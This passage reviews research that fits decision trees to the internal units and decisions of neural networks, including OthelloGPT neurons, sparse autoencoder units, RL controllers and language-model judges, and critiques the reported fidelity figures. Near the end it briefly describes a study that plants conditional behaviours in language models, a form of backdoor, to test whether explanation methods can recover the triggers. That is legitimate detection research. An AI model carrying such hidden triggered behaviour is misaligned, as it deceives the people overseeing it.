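The depth limit restricts which rules the trees can express. Whether a move captures a line of n discs depends on n + 2 squares: the empty square, the n opposing discs, and the player's own disc at the far end. Four questions are enough to confirm a capture of one or two discs but not of three, and the study gives a rule with five conditions as an example of what its trees may miss. The trees can also use only the 320 facts, which don't include the move number, and the 2024 report had found neurons that mainly track it. Four questions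 about individual squares aren't enough to count the discs on a board, so such a neuron would probably get a low score even though its rule can be stated in one short sentence.

To find out whether trees were the right form, the study tried two other methods on the same board facts:

- Lasso regression predicts a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of board facts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
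- RIPPER, an older rule-learning program, builds a list of "and" rules that predict whether the neuron is on.

The trees scored higher than lasso on R² and higher than RIPPER on F1. Lasso is at a disadvantage because a legal capture requires several facts to be true at once, and a weighted sum adds something for each true fact even when the others are false. RIPPER can express the same kind of rule as a tree, so its lower scores presumably come from how it searches for rules.

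The study also compared the trees with the neurons' input weights. If a neuron's weights line up strongly with the probe direction for "C4 is mine", the neuron probably uses that fact. This gives a list of facts for each neuron without looking at when it fires. The facts that the trees used overlapped with these lists more than the facts that lasso or RIPPER selected did. This is some evidence that the trees use the same facts as the neurons, rather than facts that merely correlate with them.

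### Changing the network to test the trees

A tree can predict a neuron well even if the neuron has no effect on the network's moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* therefore tested the effect of replacing neurons with their trees' outputs. It replaced every neuron whose tree had an R² above 0.7, across whole groups of layers, excluding layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6, when the study instead removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activation. So these neurons matter for predicting legal moves, and the trees preserve most of their contribution.

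A second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, it used two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. One, chosen at random, was the target, and the other was the control. The experiment then set to zero all neurons whose trees matched the target pattern. If the trees are right, this should reduce the square's probability when the target pattern makes the move legal, and have much less effect when only the control pattern does.

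| Effect on the square's probability | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases below 10% of original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% of original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases below 1% of original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

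The effect goes in the predicted direction on every measure, but its size varies widely between measures. The study's abstract reports a roughly 5- to 10-fold stronger effect for target patterns, which matches only the last two rows, and only when the 12 squares around the centre are excluded. The average fall in probability is about twice as large for the target as for the control. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target cases. The study concludes that the network must have other ways of recognising these moves.

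Trees also describe only when a neuron fires, and neurons that fire under the same condition can do different things. An appendix to the study looks at the four neurons with the highest F1 for "the last move flipped the disc on G2". Two of them add the information that G2 now belongs to the opponent, while the other two have different functions related to G2. Understanding what a neuron contributes therefore requires looking at its output weights as well as its tree.

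A bachelor's thesis project also found some evidence against the idea that neurons act as separate rules. It defined rules for which discs a move flips, found neurons whose activity matched each rule, and fixed all other neurons at their average activation. The network then tracked which discs changed colour no better than with every neuron fixed, except in later layers, where many neurons matched some rule and so were not fixed. If the matching neurons did the flipping, the network should still have tracked these changes. The project tested hand-defined rules, not trees, so trees might have picked out a better set of neurons.

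### Separating mixed signals with sparse units

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A tree then has to spend its few questions on all of them. Researchers use two tools to split such mixtures into units that might be easier to describe:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a list of activations x as a weighted sum of learned directions, x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i, where most of the weights f_i(x) are zero on any given input. Each direction d_i is a unit, and f_i(x) is its activation.
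- A transcoder, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it, is a wider replacement for an MLP in which only a few units are active at a time. It imitates the MLP's calculation, while an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives.

Karvonen and colleagues had already scored autoencoder units against single board facts, which is like using a tree with one question. For each fact, they found the unit that matched it best and recorded its F1. The average was 0.52 for OthelloGPT and 0.27 for a copy of the network with random weights, so about half the score was available without any training. Tree scores would benefit from the same control, since a unit in an untrained network can still respond to which moves are in its input.

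The master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) combined sparse units with trees. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games on a 6×6 board, and 99.62% of its top predictions were legal moves. Zhang then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder for each layer, each with 8,192 units, many of which never became active. Substituting any one transcoder or autoencoder into the network lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points, so the sparse units kept nearly all the information necessary for the network's predictions.

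The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no facts. These covered the state of each square, the last six moves, which squares were already used, the directions of the latest flips, the number of discs on the board and the number of legal moves. For each unit, Zhang collected equal numbers of examples with the unit on and off and tried trees of depth up to 10. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the tree with the best F1 if none reached 0.99.

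Some of the rules are very simple. One autoencoder unit in layer 0 is on exactly when no one has played on square 8, and its tree has a single question and an F1 of 1.000. A transcoder unit in layer 1 detects the endgame with the rule that the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves, which has an F1 of 0.959. This rule looks short partly because the vocabulary already includes "fewer than three legal moves", though working that out from the board takes many steps.

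For each layer, the next table gives the share of units whose trees had an F1 above 0.99 and the share whose trees had an F1 above 0.90. The 0.90 columns are calculated from the thesis's counts.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
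| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later ones hold complex combinations. The 0.99 columns support this, since the share of units that a tree describes almost perfectly falls from each layer to the next for both the transcoder and the autoencoder. The pattern is much less clear at a threshold of 0.90. The transcoder share falls until layer 3 and then rises, so it is higher at layer 5 than at layer 2. The autoencoder share rises before it falls.

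A unit can score above 0.90 and still be hard to understand. Zhang says most of the layer 5 trees in this range are too deep and complex for people to follow. In layer 4, 74% of the units that Zhang counts as interpretable need trees of depth 5 to 10.

The percentages also depend on which units are counted. In layer 0, 543 transcoder units were active at least once, but only 258 had enough examples to fit a tree. The 150 units above 0.99 are therefore 58.1% of the units with trees but 27.6% of the active ones. The minimum was only three examples with the unit on and three with it off, which is too few to tell a real rule from one that fits by chance. Some units are also near-copies of others. One that detects an almost full board has 29 duplicates.

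Zhang partly addressed this by finding how many units each layer needs to keep accuracy at about 99.5%. Layer 0 of the transcoder needs 291 units, and 150 of them (51.5%) have a tree with an F1 above 0.99. Layer 5 needs 800 units, and only two have such a tree. So the decline at the 0.99 threshold isn't caused by large numbers of superfluous units in the last layer.

### Why some units have no good tree

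A low score could mean that a single tree is too weak to express the unit's rule, or that the vocabulary lacks the facts the rule depends on. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang also fitted random forests of 100 trees with the same facts and maximum depth. If a forest predicts a unit well and a single tree doesn't, the necessary facts must be in the vocabulary.

| Result, with F1 above 0.9 as success | Transcoder units | Autoencoder units |
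|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest both succeed | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest succeeds | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither succeeds | 13.1% | 20.0% |

For the few remaining units, only the single tree succeeds, usually because the forest overfits a small number of examples. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is the vocabulary and that better board facts would help more than a stronger classifier. The autoencoder results fit this conclusion. But for the transcoders, the second and third rows are almost equal, so a stronger classifier would give good descriptions to about as many additional units as it would leave without one.

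The third row is also weaker evidence about the vocabulary than it appears. A forest can fail because a unit has few examples, or because its rule depends on small contributions from many squares, which trees of depth 10 handle badly even if every square is in the vocabulary. Zhang inspected one such unit in layer 4, whose F1 rose only from 0.818 with a tree to 0.863 with a forest, and took the small gain as confirmation that facts were missing from the vocabulary. Adding facts and showing that the score rises would be more convincing.

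The forest comparison is also hard to reconcile with the results by layer. Across all layers, single trees have an F1 above 0.90 for 66.7% of transcoder units and 49.8% of autoencoder units. But in the forest comparison, trees and forests both exceed 0.9 for 70.3% of autoencoder units, which should be impossible if the trees are the same. The two analyses must have used different samples or different fits. The gap of 20 percentage points between the two autoencoder figures is a reason to treat all these shares as approximate.

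### Editing the sparse units

Zhang also changed the activations of sparse units to test whether the network's predictions would follow the trees' rules. One experiment used two transcoder units in layer 0, whose rules are "the last move was on square 32" and "the last move was on square 18". Zhang swapped their activations in a game where the last move was on square 32, and the network's predictions changed as if it had been on square 18. The probability of moves legal only after a move on 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

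A second experiment had a weaker result. Zhang switched off nine transcoder units in layer 4 whose rules concern an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while switching off an unrelated unit left it at 0.02%. But the probability of moves legal only with the disc fell only slightly, from 25.68% to 21.84%. The network still mostly used the real board, so other units must carry the same information. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

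Zhang ran six such experiments, all on a single game of 32 moves, and presents them as case studies. They show that some units with high scores affect the network's moves in the way their rules suggest, but they don't show how common such units are. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found smaller effects, but averaged them over 60 squares and 500 test games.

### Did sparse units break a ceiling?

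Zhang argues that trees fitted to raw neurons had reached an R² of only about 0.8 because neurons mix several signals, and that using sparse units raised the score to an F1 above 0.99. If so, much of the apparent complexity of neurons would come from studying the wrong units. But the two studies differ in nearly every other way too, so the change of units may not explain the higher score.

| | *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* | Zhang |
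|---|---|---|
| Board and network | 8×8, eight layers | 6×6, six layers |
| Units | MLP neurons | Transcoder and autoencoder units |
| Score behind the comparison | R², for the strength of activation | F1, for on or off |
| Board facts | 320 | About 700 |
| Maximum depth of trees | 4 | 10 |
| Examples | Positions from 6,000 games | Equal numbers with the unit on and off |

Using different scores is enough to undermine the comparison. Suppose a unit is off for 80% of inputs, has an activation of 1 for 10%, and 3 for the other 10%. A tree that predicts exactly when the unit is on, but not how strongly, has an F1 of 1. Its best guess for the activation is 0 when the unit is off and 2 when it is on. The average squared error is then 0.2 and the variance of the activation is 0.84, so the same tree has an R² of 1 − 0.2/0.84, or about 0.76.

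Most of the other differences also favour the thesis. Its trees can be deeper and have more facts to choose from, and its balanced examples tend to raise F1 for units that are rarely on. Raw neurons also seem able to reach high scores, since the 2024 report found 610 in the larger network with an F1 above 0.99, without any sparse units. The report matched these neurons to hand-written groups of patterns, some of which would need trees deeper than 4, so the later tree study's depth limit may partly explain its lower scores.

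Sparse units may still be easier to describe than neurons. A fair way to test this would be to fit trees to both in the same network, with the same facts, tree depth, examples and score. Zhang's 6×6 network would suit this well, since the transcoders imitate its MLPs and the raw neurons are available for comparison.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, used decision trees to interpret part of a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a formula made of clauses such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false", and the network has to predict whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were 32 possible assignments. The two-layer network was right 99.76% of the time.

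The attention patterns showed that the first layer gathers the two parts of each clause, but they revealed much less about the second layer, whose computation happens in an MLP with 512 neurons. Palumbo and colleagues found that only 34 of these neurons have a real effect on the answer, and that each pushes it towards "satisfiable". They also noticed that a neuron's activity depends on which choices of true and false for the variables satisfy the formula. They therefore fitted a tree to each neuron to predict whether its activation was above 0.5. The tree's inputs were 32 yes-or-no facts, each giving whether a particular choice satisfies the formula.

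For comparison, each neuron was also described by a simpler rule, under which it is on if any of a certain set of choices satisfies the formula. These "or" rules are easier to read but can't express everything the neurons do, because satisfying a formula with certain choices makes some neurons less active. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits for two kinds of error.

| | Trees | "Or" rules |
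|---|---|---|
| Formulas with at least one of the 34 neurons predicted wrongly | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Formulas on which the network's answer changes when the description replaces the neurons | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The first row is a strict test because all 34 predictions have to be right at once. If the errors were independent, an 18.2% failure rate would mean that each tree is wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas. The trees describe the neurons better, but the "or" rules preserved the network's answers better when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons with the descriptions.

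This is probably because of how the network combines the neurons. One strongly active neuron is enough to make it answer "satisfiable", so getting a few of the others wrong matters little. The serious mistake is to switch on a neuron for a formula that has no solution. An "or" rule can never do this, because it needs at least one choice that works, but a tree can, because some of its "on" paths may consist entirely of "no" answers. The "or" rules change the network's answer on 0.29% of formulas, close to the 0.24% that the network gets wrong. They may be a better description of how to solve the puzzle correctly than of what these particular neurons do.

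## Trees fitted to the decisions of whole models and agents

A tree can be trained to predict a model's final output, such as the class a network gives an image, the action a controller takes, or a language model's judgement of a message. Classifiers are the simpler case, because a mistake on one input doesn't affect the next. An agent's actions change the situations it faces next, so a tree that nearly always picks the same action as the agent can still do far worse at the task.

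### Image classifiers

Ordinary trees handle images badly, since the brightness of a single pixel reveals almost nothing. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced questions about single features with learned filters. A filter gives every pixel a weight, and the tree takes the right-hand branch with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)).

Here x·w is the weighted sum of the pixels, b is a constant, β controls how abrupt the choice is, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The tree is "soft" because its branches are probabilistic. Each leaf has fixed probabilities for the classes, and the prediction comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining one prediction would have involved every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton fixed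 the size of the tree in advance and adjusted all the filters together, instead of fitting the tree greedily.

They compared trees trained only on the true answers with trees that also learned from neural networks' predictions. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, predict the winner of a Connect Four game from a board position, and recognise capital letters from simple measurements of their shape.

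| Task | Depth | Accuracy, tree trained on true answers | Accuracy, tree trained with network's help | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

These figures are all task accuracies. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the accuracies put bounds on it. On the digits, the tree is wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%. They disagree on at most 4.03% of images, if they never err on the same one, and at least 2.45%, if the tree repeats all the network's errors, so fidelity is between about 96.0% and 97.6%. For the letters, the same calculation gives 76.9% to 85.1%.

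A soft tree takes much more reading than an ordinary tree of the same depth. A fidelity of 96% at depth 8 would normally suggest a fairly simple model, but each question in the digit tree weighs 784 pixels, and a full tree of depth 8 has 255 questions, or about 200,000 weights. Some of the filters still make sense to a person. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one of the last filters separates 3s from 8s by whether there is ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8.

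Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace the network with a tree whose decisions people could examine. They did not claim that the tree revealed the network's reasoning. They describe it as imitating the network's outputs while working "in a completely different way".

Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, kept ordinary yes-or-no questions and changed the feature vocabulary instead. They took ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and retrained its last layer to sort photographs into eight classes, or four in an easier version. They then built the tree in three steps:

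1. Using a separate collection of over 60,000 images with labelled objects, materials and colours, they trained a linear classifier for each of about 200 concepts, such as "wheel". Its input was the activations in one part of ResNet50.
2. They discarded the concept classifiers that were less than 75% accurate and ran the rest on the photographs, which gave a list of yes-or-no facts for each one.
3. They fitted CART trees of various depths to predict ResNet50's class from these facts.

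With four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree of depth 5 had a fidelity of 91.3%. Its rules look sensible. For example, it labels an image with a wheel "car", and one with an eyebrow but no wheel "person". Deeper trees did little better, and even with eight classes, fidelity began to level off beyond depth 10.

This result is hard to interpret because the concept classifiers take the network's own activations as input. In the part of the network that worked best, their accuracy averaged about 84%. A classifier meant to detect wheels may partly respond to whatever ResNet50 has already computed about cars. The tree could then look simple because most of the computation happens in the network, before the tree's first question. Fitting a tree to concept labels that people assign to the photographs would show how much of the 91.3% depends on using the network's activations.

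### Copying a controller

A controller, or policy, repeatedly chooses an action based on the current state of its surroundings. Researchers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The total reward from one run is called the return.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, tested how closely a tree has to match a controller to perform as well. Their main task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At each time step, the controller receives the car's position and velocity and can push left, push right or do nothing. The car loses a point for every step until it reaches the top, and a run fails after 200 steps. The original controller, a network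 with 1,419 parameters, had an average return of −154.

Dahlin and colleagues recorded the network's actions over 1,500 runs and used them to fit soft and ordinary trees of depth 2 to 9. The best soft tree had depth 5. Its average return was a little below the network's, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Deeper soft trees agreed less with the network, apparently because they overfitted. Ordinary trees kept improving with depth and matched or slightly beat the network from depth 7 on. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that in this task about 80% agreement with the network was enough for comparable performance.

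The 80% figure doesn't apply to other tasks, partly because of how they measured agreement. They compared the tree and the network on a grid of 10,000 evenly spaced combinations of position and velocity, some of which a car driven by the network may never reach. Agreement on the states it does reach could be much higher or lower.

Dahlin and colleagues' second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, shows that agreement and return can be only loosely related. Agreement was about the same for ordinary trees of every depth. A tree with three questions earned the maximum return of 200, as did every deeper tree except the one of depth 3. For soft trees, agreement and return were not obviously related. They suggest that their grid contained many states that a good controller rarely encounters.

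They also concluded that soft trees need fewer parameters than ordinary ones for the same performance, but this is less certain. The best soft tree has 190 parameters, and they give 330 for the ordinary tree of depth 7, counting two for each question. But a tree of depth 7 has at most 127 questions, and therefore at most 254 parameters. The soft tree can be shallower because one of its questions can divide the states along a slanted line that combines position and velocity, whereas an ordinary tree has to approximate that line with a staircase of single-feature questions.

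### Why agreement and performance come apart

Suppose a tree agrees with a controller on 95% of states, and a run lasts 50 steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of disagreement, the probability that the tree matches the controller throughout the run is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. With 99% agreement, it is still only 60.5%.

How much this matters depends on the cost of a wrong action. Suppose the controller earns one point per step. If the first disagreement ends the run, the tree earns on average

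0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^50 ≈ 17.5 points

out of 50. If every disagreement is harmless, it earns all 50. The same fidelity is therefore compatible with keeping anywhere from 35% to 100% of the return. Mountain Car is close to the harmless end. At 80% agreement, a run of 154 steps would contain about 31 disagreements, but pushing the wrong way for a moment costs the car very little. Balancing the pole can be much closer to the other end, as the experiment by Bastani and colleagues showed.

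The independence assumption is unrealistic for two reasons, which have opposite effects. Successive states are similar, so a tree that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. Disagreements therefore cluster, and more runs have none than if errors were independent. But a wrong action can also take the system into states the controller would never have reached. The training data contain no examples of these states, so the tree's predictions there are little more than guesses, and one mistake leads to others. An ordinary fidelity score does not detect this problem, because its test states also come from the controller's own runs.

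One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, which *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses to fit a tree to an agent. The researcher lets the tree act, records the states it reaches, and finds out what the original agent would have done in each. The researcher then adds these examples to the training data, fits the tree again, and repeats. The researcher must be able to query the agent in any state, because recordings of its past behaviour don't cover the states that the tree reaches by mistake. Fidelity can also now be measured on either the states that the agent reaches or those that the tree reaches. The first is more relevant to understanding the agent, and the second to predicting how well the tree will perform.

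Some studies use surrogate trees without reporting their depth or fidelity. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a language model turned the path through a surrogate tree into an explanation of a simulated rescue robot's action. The 32 participants preferred these explanations to ones filled in from a template. But the paper reports neither measure, so readers cannot tell how often the explanations described rules that the robot actually followed.

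### Trees against linear surrogates

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared decision trees with two other surrogates. They trained agents on three games using three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). The Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner have 9 and 18 possible actions. Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently, has four. For the Atari games, a neural network compressed the screen images into 16 numbers, which served as the features. Lunar Lander's eight features are physical quantities such as height, speed and angle.

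Qian and colleagues recorded the states each agent visited and the actions it took, then fitted all three surrogates to all of these records. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

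| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

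The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with no questions copies such an agent perfectly. This result correctly reflects how simple the agent's behaviour is, but it can't be used to compare surrogates.

We also learn little about the agents from linear regression's failure, because the method treats action 9 as lying between actions 8 and 10, although the numbering is arbitrary. Logistic regression is a fairer comparison with the tree, and neither is consistently better.

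The DQN agent in Lunar Lander is the clearest case in which the surrogate that agreed more often with the agent performed worse. The tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree kept less than half of the agent's return while logistic regression nearly doubled it. This agent was one of the weaker ones, and dividing by a low return inflates these ratios, but logistic regression still earned a higher return than the tree.

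Qian and colleagues respond by making return their main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with its surrogate, but it would be a mistake when measuring interpretability. A surrogate that earns twice the agent's return must be acting differently from the agent, so people who studied it would learn a better way to land but be misled about what the network does.

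The results also don't show that shallow trees are enough, because Qian and colleagues drew the trees at depth 3 for readability but scored the full, unpruned trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), by contrast, prunes the trees it extracts from agents and uses the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability.

Parts of an agent's behaviour may still be simple. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree for the PPO agent covers the states where feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The agent took the same action in 99.7% of these 76,141 states. A reader can check the conditions but can't tell what they mean, because the 16 features have no names. The Lunar Lander tree is much easier to understand. For example, on one path the main engine fires if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity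 is at most 0.02.

*ReShap* also includes a study in which 50 people saw states from Ms. Pac-Man together with the PPO agent's tree and had to work out the tree's action. The study recorded their answers, how long they took and how much they trusted the tree. This design can show whether people can follow a small tree, but not whether they understand the agent, because the correct answer was the tree's action and not the network's. Participants answered only four questions, and the questions as printed don't fit the published tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree first splits on feature 13. The study therefore provides little support for the paper's conclusion that its method preserves "human comprehension and trust".

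### Grading different kinds of network

*ReShap* compares surrogates for the same agents. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses trees to compare different kinds of network trained for the same task. As in the Othello studies, the trees predict the responses of neurons inside a network, here a controller, but the aim is to measure how interpretable the whole controller is.

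There were three tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, making a simulated two-legged animal run, and steering a car from camera images. For each neuron in a chosen layer, Wang and colleagues fitted a tree of depth 3 or less, which predicted the neuron's activation from facts such as the car's speed and distance from the centre of the lane. They treated each path through a tree as a strategy, for instance "the car is to the right of the centre and pointing further right". From the paths they calculated several scores:

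- Explanation size is the number of paths per neuron and their average length.
- Response variance is how much a neuron's activation varies between states on the same path.
- The mutual information gap measures whether each strategy has a neuron of its own.

Leaving out a correction for overlapping paths, the gap for a path P is

(I(best neuron; P) − I(second-best neuron; P)) / H(P).

H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the path applies, and I is how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces that uncertainty. The score is the average over all paths. It is high if each strategy has one neuron that reveals much more about it than any other neuron does.

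| Network | Running: paths per neuron | Running: information gap | Driving: paths per neuron | Driving: information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5.66 | 0.182 | 4.88 | 0.135 |
| GRU | 5.78 | 0.183 | 3.88 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 5.62 | 0.145 | 4.25 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN | 6.00 | 0.188 | 5.25 | 0.159 |
| CfC | 5.94 | 0.160 | 5.50 | 0.139 |
| NCP | 3.94 | 0.216 | 4.12 | 0.390 |

GRUs and LSTMs are common networks with a memory of earlier steps. ODE-RNNs and CfCs have internal states that change continuously over time. NCPs, or neural circuit policies, also work in continuous time but have few connections between their neurons. Two of the paper's authors, Hasani and Rus, had helped to develop NCPs. NCPs were the most interpretable on most scores, but in driving the GRU had fewer and shorter paths. When Wang and colleagues repeated the pendulum analysis with different limits on leaf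 size and different amounts of pruning, the NCP had the largest information gap in four of five settings.

A small explanation size can be misleading because it doesn't measure how well the tree fits. If the available facts don't predict a neuron's response, pruning removes the useless questions and leaves a very small tree. One of the eight neurons examined in the driving NCP had a tree with no questions, the shortest possible explanation. Removing that neuron didn't affect the driving, so it was probably irrelevant, but an important neuron that responded to something outside the vocabulary would look equally simple. Response variance partly guards against this, because a neuron that the tree fails to predict will usually vary a lot within a path.

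Wang and colleagues found that networks with a larger information gap also tended to have smaller explanations, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.77 across the three tasks. They take this as evidence that the gap tracks how interpretable a network is to people. But the gap and the explanation size both come from the same trees, so some correlation is unsurprising.

Their test with people is more direct than *ReShap*'s. Participants saw a camera image and the rules extracted from a network's neurons, then guessed which of two steering movements the car would make. They were right 64.8% of the time with the NCP and 60.3% with other networks (random guessing would give 50%). The reported spreads of 6.5 and 5.3 points are larger than the 4.5-point difference, so the study is weak evidence that NCPs are easier to predict. Satisfaction differed more, at 0.971 against 0.814, which suggests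 that the NCP's rules improved people's satisfaction more than their predictions.

The trees did identify some behaviour worth knowing about. In the running task, one neuron's tree had a branch for a foot touching the ground too early. When the neuron's activation was in that branch's range, the animal's reward for forward movement at the next step averaged 5.41, compared with 6.24 at other times. Another branch described the start of a forward flip. The reward there was higher than usual at first (7.15 against 5.36) but lower than usual three steps later (5.00 against 6.66). An engineer could monitor that neuron for warnings of a fall.

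### Language models

Researchers have rarely fitted trees to the decisions of language models, and no good study appears to report both a tree's depth and its fidelity to such a model. So nobody yet knows how a typical language model would score on this measure, even for a narrow decision such as whether to refuse a request.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) is the closest existing study. It plants behaviours in language models that appear only under certain conditions, then tests whether different methods can recover those conditions. Because the behaviours are planted, the researcher knows the right answer and can check each method against it. Surrogate trees are one of the baselines. Some of the planted conditions cover a single connected region of inputs, and others cover several separate regions. The study scores a method on whether it finds the planted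 rule itself, and also on whether its highest-ranked rules apply to the same inputs as the planted one. The second score is less strict, since differently worded rules can apply to the same inputs. *Pando* (2026) also plants behaviours, by training language models to follow decision trees of depth 1 to 4.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does report fidelity, but for lists of rules instead of trees. It studies language models that judge whether text is harmful. Each rule says that one concept leads to a verdict despite the presence of certain others. For one of the two models in its main results, these are some of the scores:

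| Data set | Fidelity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 1.00 |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 0.93 |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 0.87 |
| XSTest | 74% | 0.81 |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 0.69 |

The same model looks almost perfectly predictable on one collection of text and much less so on another. The top score may depend heavily on the data. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, so a rule that always answered "harmful" might do nearly as well. These results show that short rules can sometimes reproduce a language model's verdicts, but the results can't be converted into a tree depth.

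Other work on language models uses different kinds of surrogate. *Learning to Explain* (2025) predicts a model's classifications by comparing sentences with learned typical examples. *LAMP* (2025) fits linear surrogates around individual inputs. Their R² was lower where the language model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, mainly because the model's answer hardly changed there, which left little variation to explain. A tree that predicts probabilities could get a low R² for the same reason, even if the model's behaviour there were very simple.

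In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a decision tree as program code for playing a cooperative cooking game, then revises the branches that work badly. The resulting trees earned 35.4% more reward than the average of the baselines. This suggests that the trees play well, but it doesn't measure how closely they match the decisions the language model would make if it played the game itself.

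## Which kinds of model can be translated into a shallow tree

When a shallow tree fits a model badly, an experiment usually can't show whether a better tree of the same depth exists, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Three separate questions arise: whether any tree computes the same function as the model, how deep the shallowest such tree is, and whether a computer can find it in reasonable time.

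Every function of n yes-or-no facts has an equivalent decision tree of depth n. The tree tests all n facts on every path, so it has one leaf for each of the 2^n possible inputs, and each leaf gives the function's output for that input. Since a tree of depth n always exists for a model with such inputs, only a much shallower tree would be informative about the model.

Many neural networks with numerical inputs also have equivalent trees, if the tree can test weighted sums of features. In a ReLU network, a common kind, each neuron outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons have positive sums, the network's output is a weighted sum of the input features. A tree can therefore test whether each neuron's sum is positive, one neuron at a time, and then test the output. For a network with 500 neurons and a yes-or-no output, this tree has a depth of at most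 501. Nobody could follow it, because every test may involve every feature.

Few functions can be translated into a shallow tree. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 questions and 32 leaves. With 20 yes-or-no facts to choose from, there are at most 20^31 × 2^32 such trees, or about 2^166, but there are 2^1,048,576 different yes-or-no functions of those facts. Almost certainly, no depth-5 tree would agree with a randomly chosen function on even 51% of inputs. Trained models are not random functions, so the count doesn't predict how well a tree would fit a particular model, but it does mean that a good fit is informative about the model.

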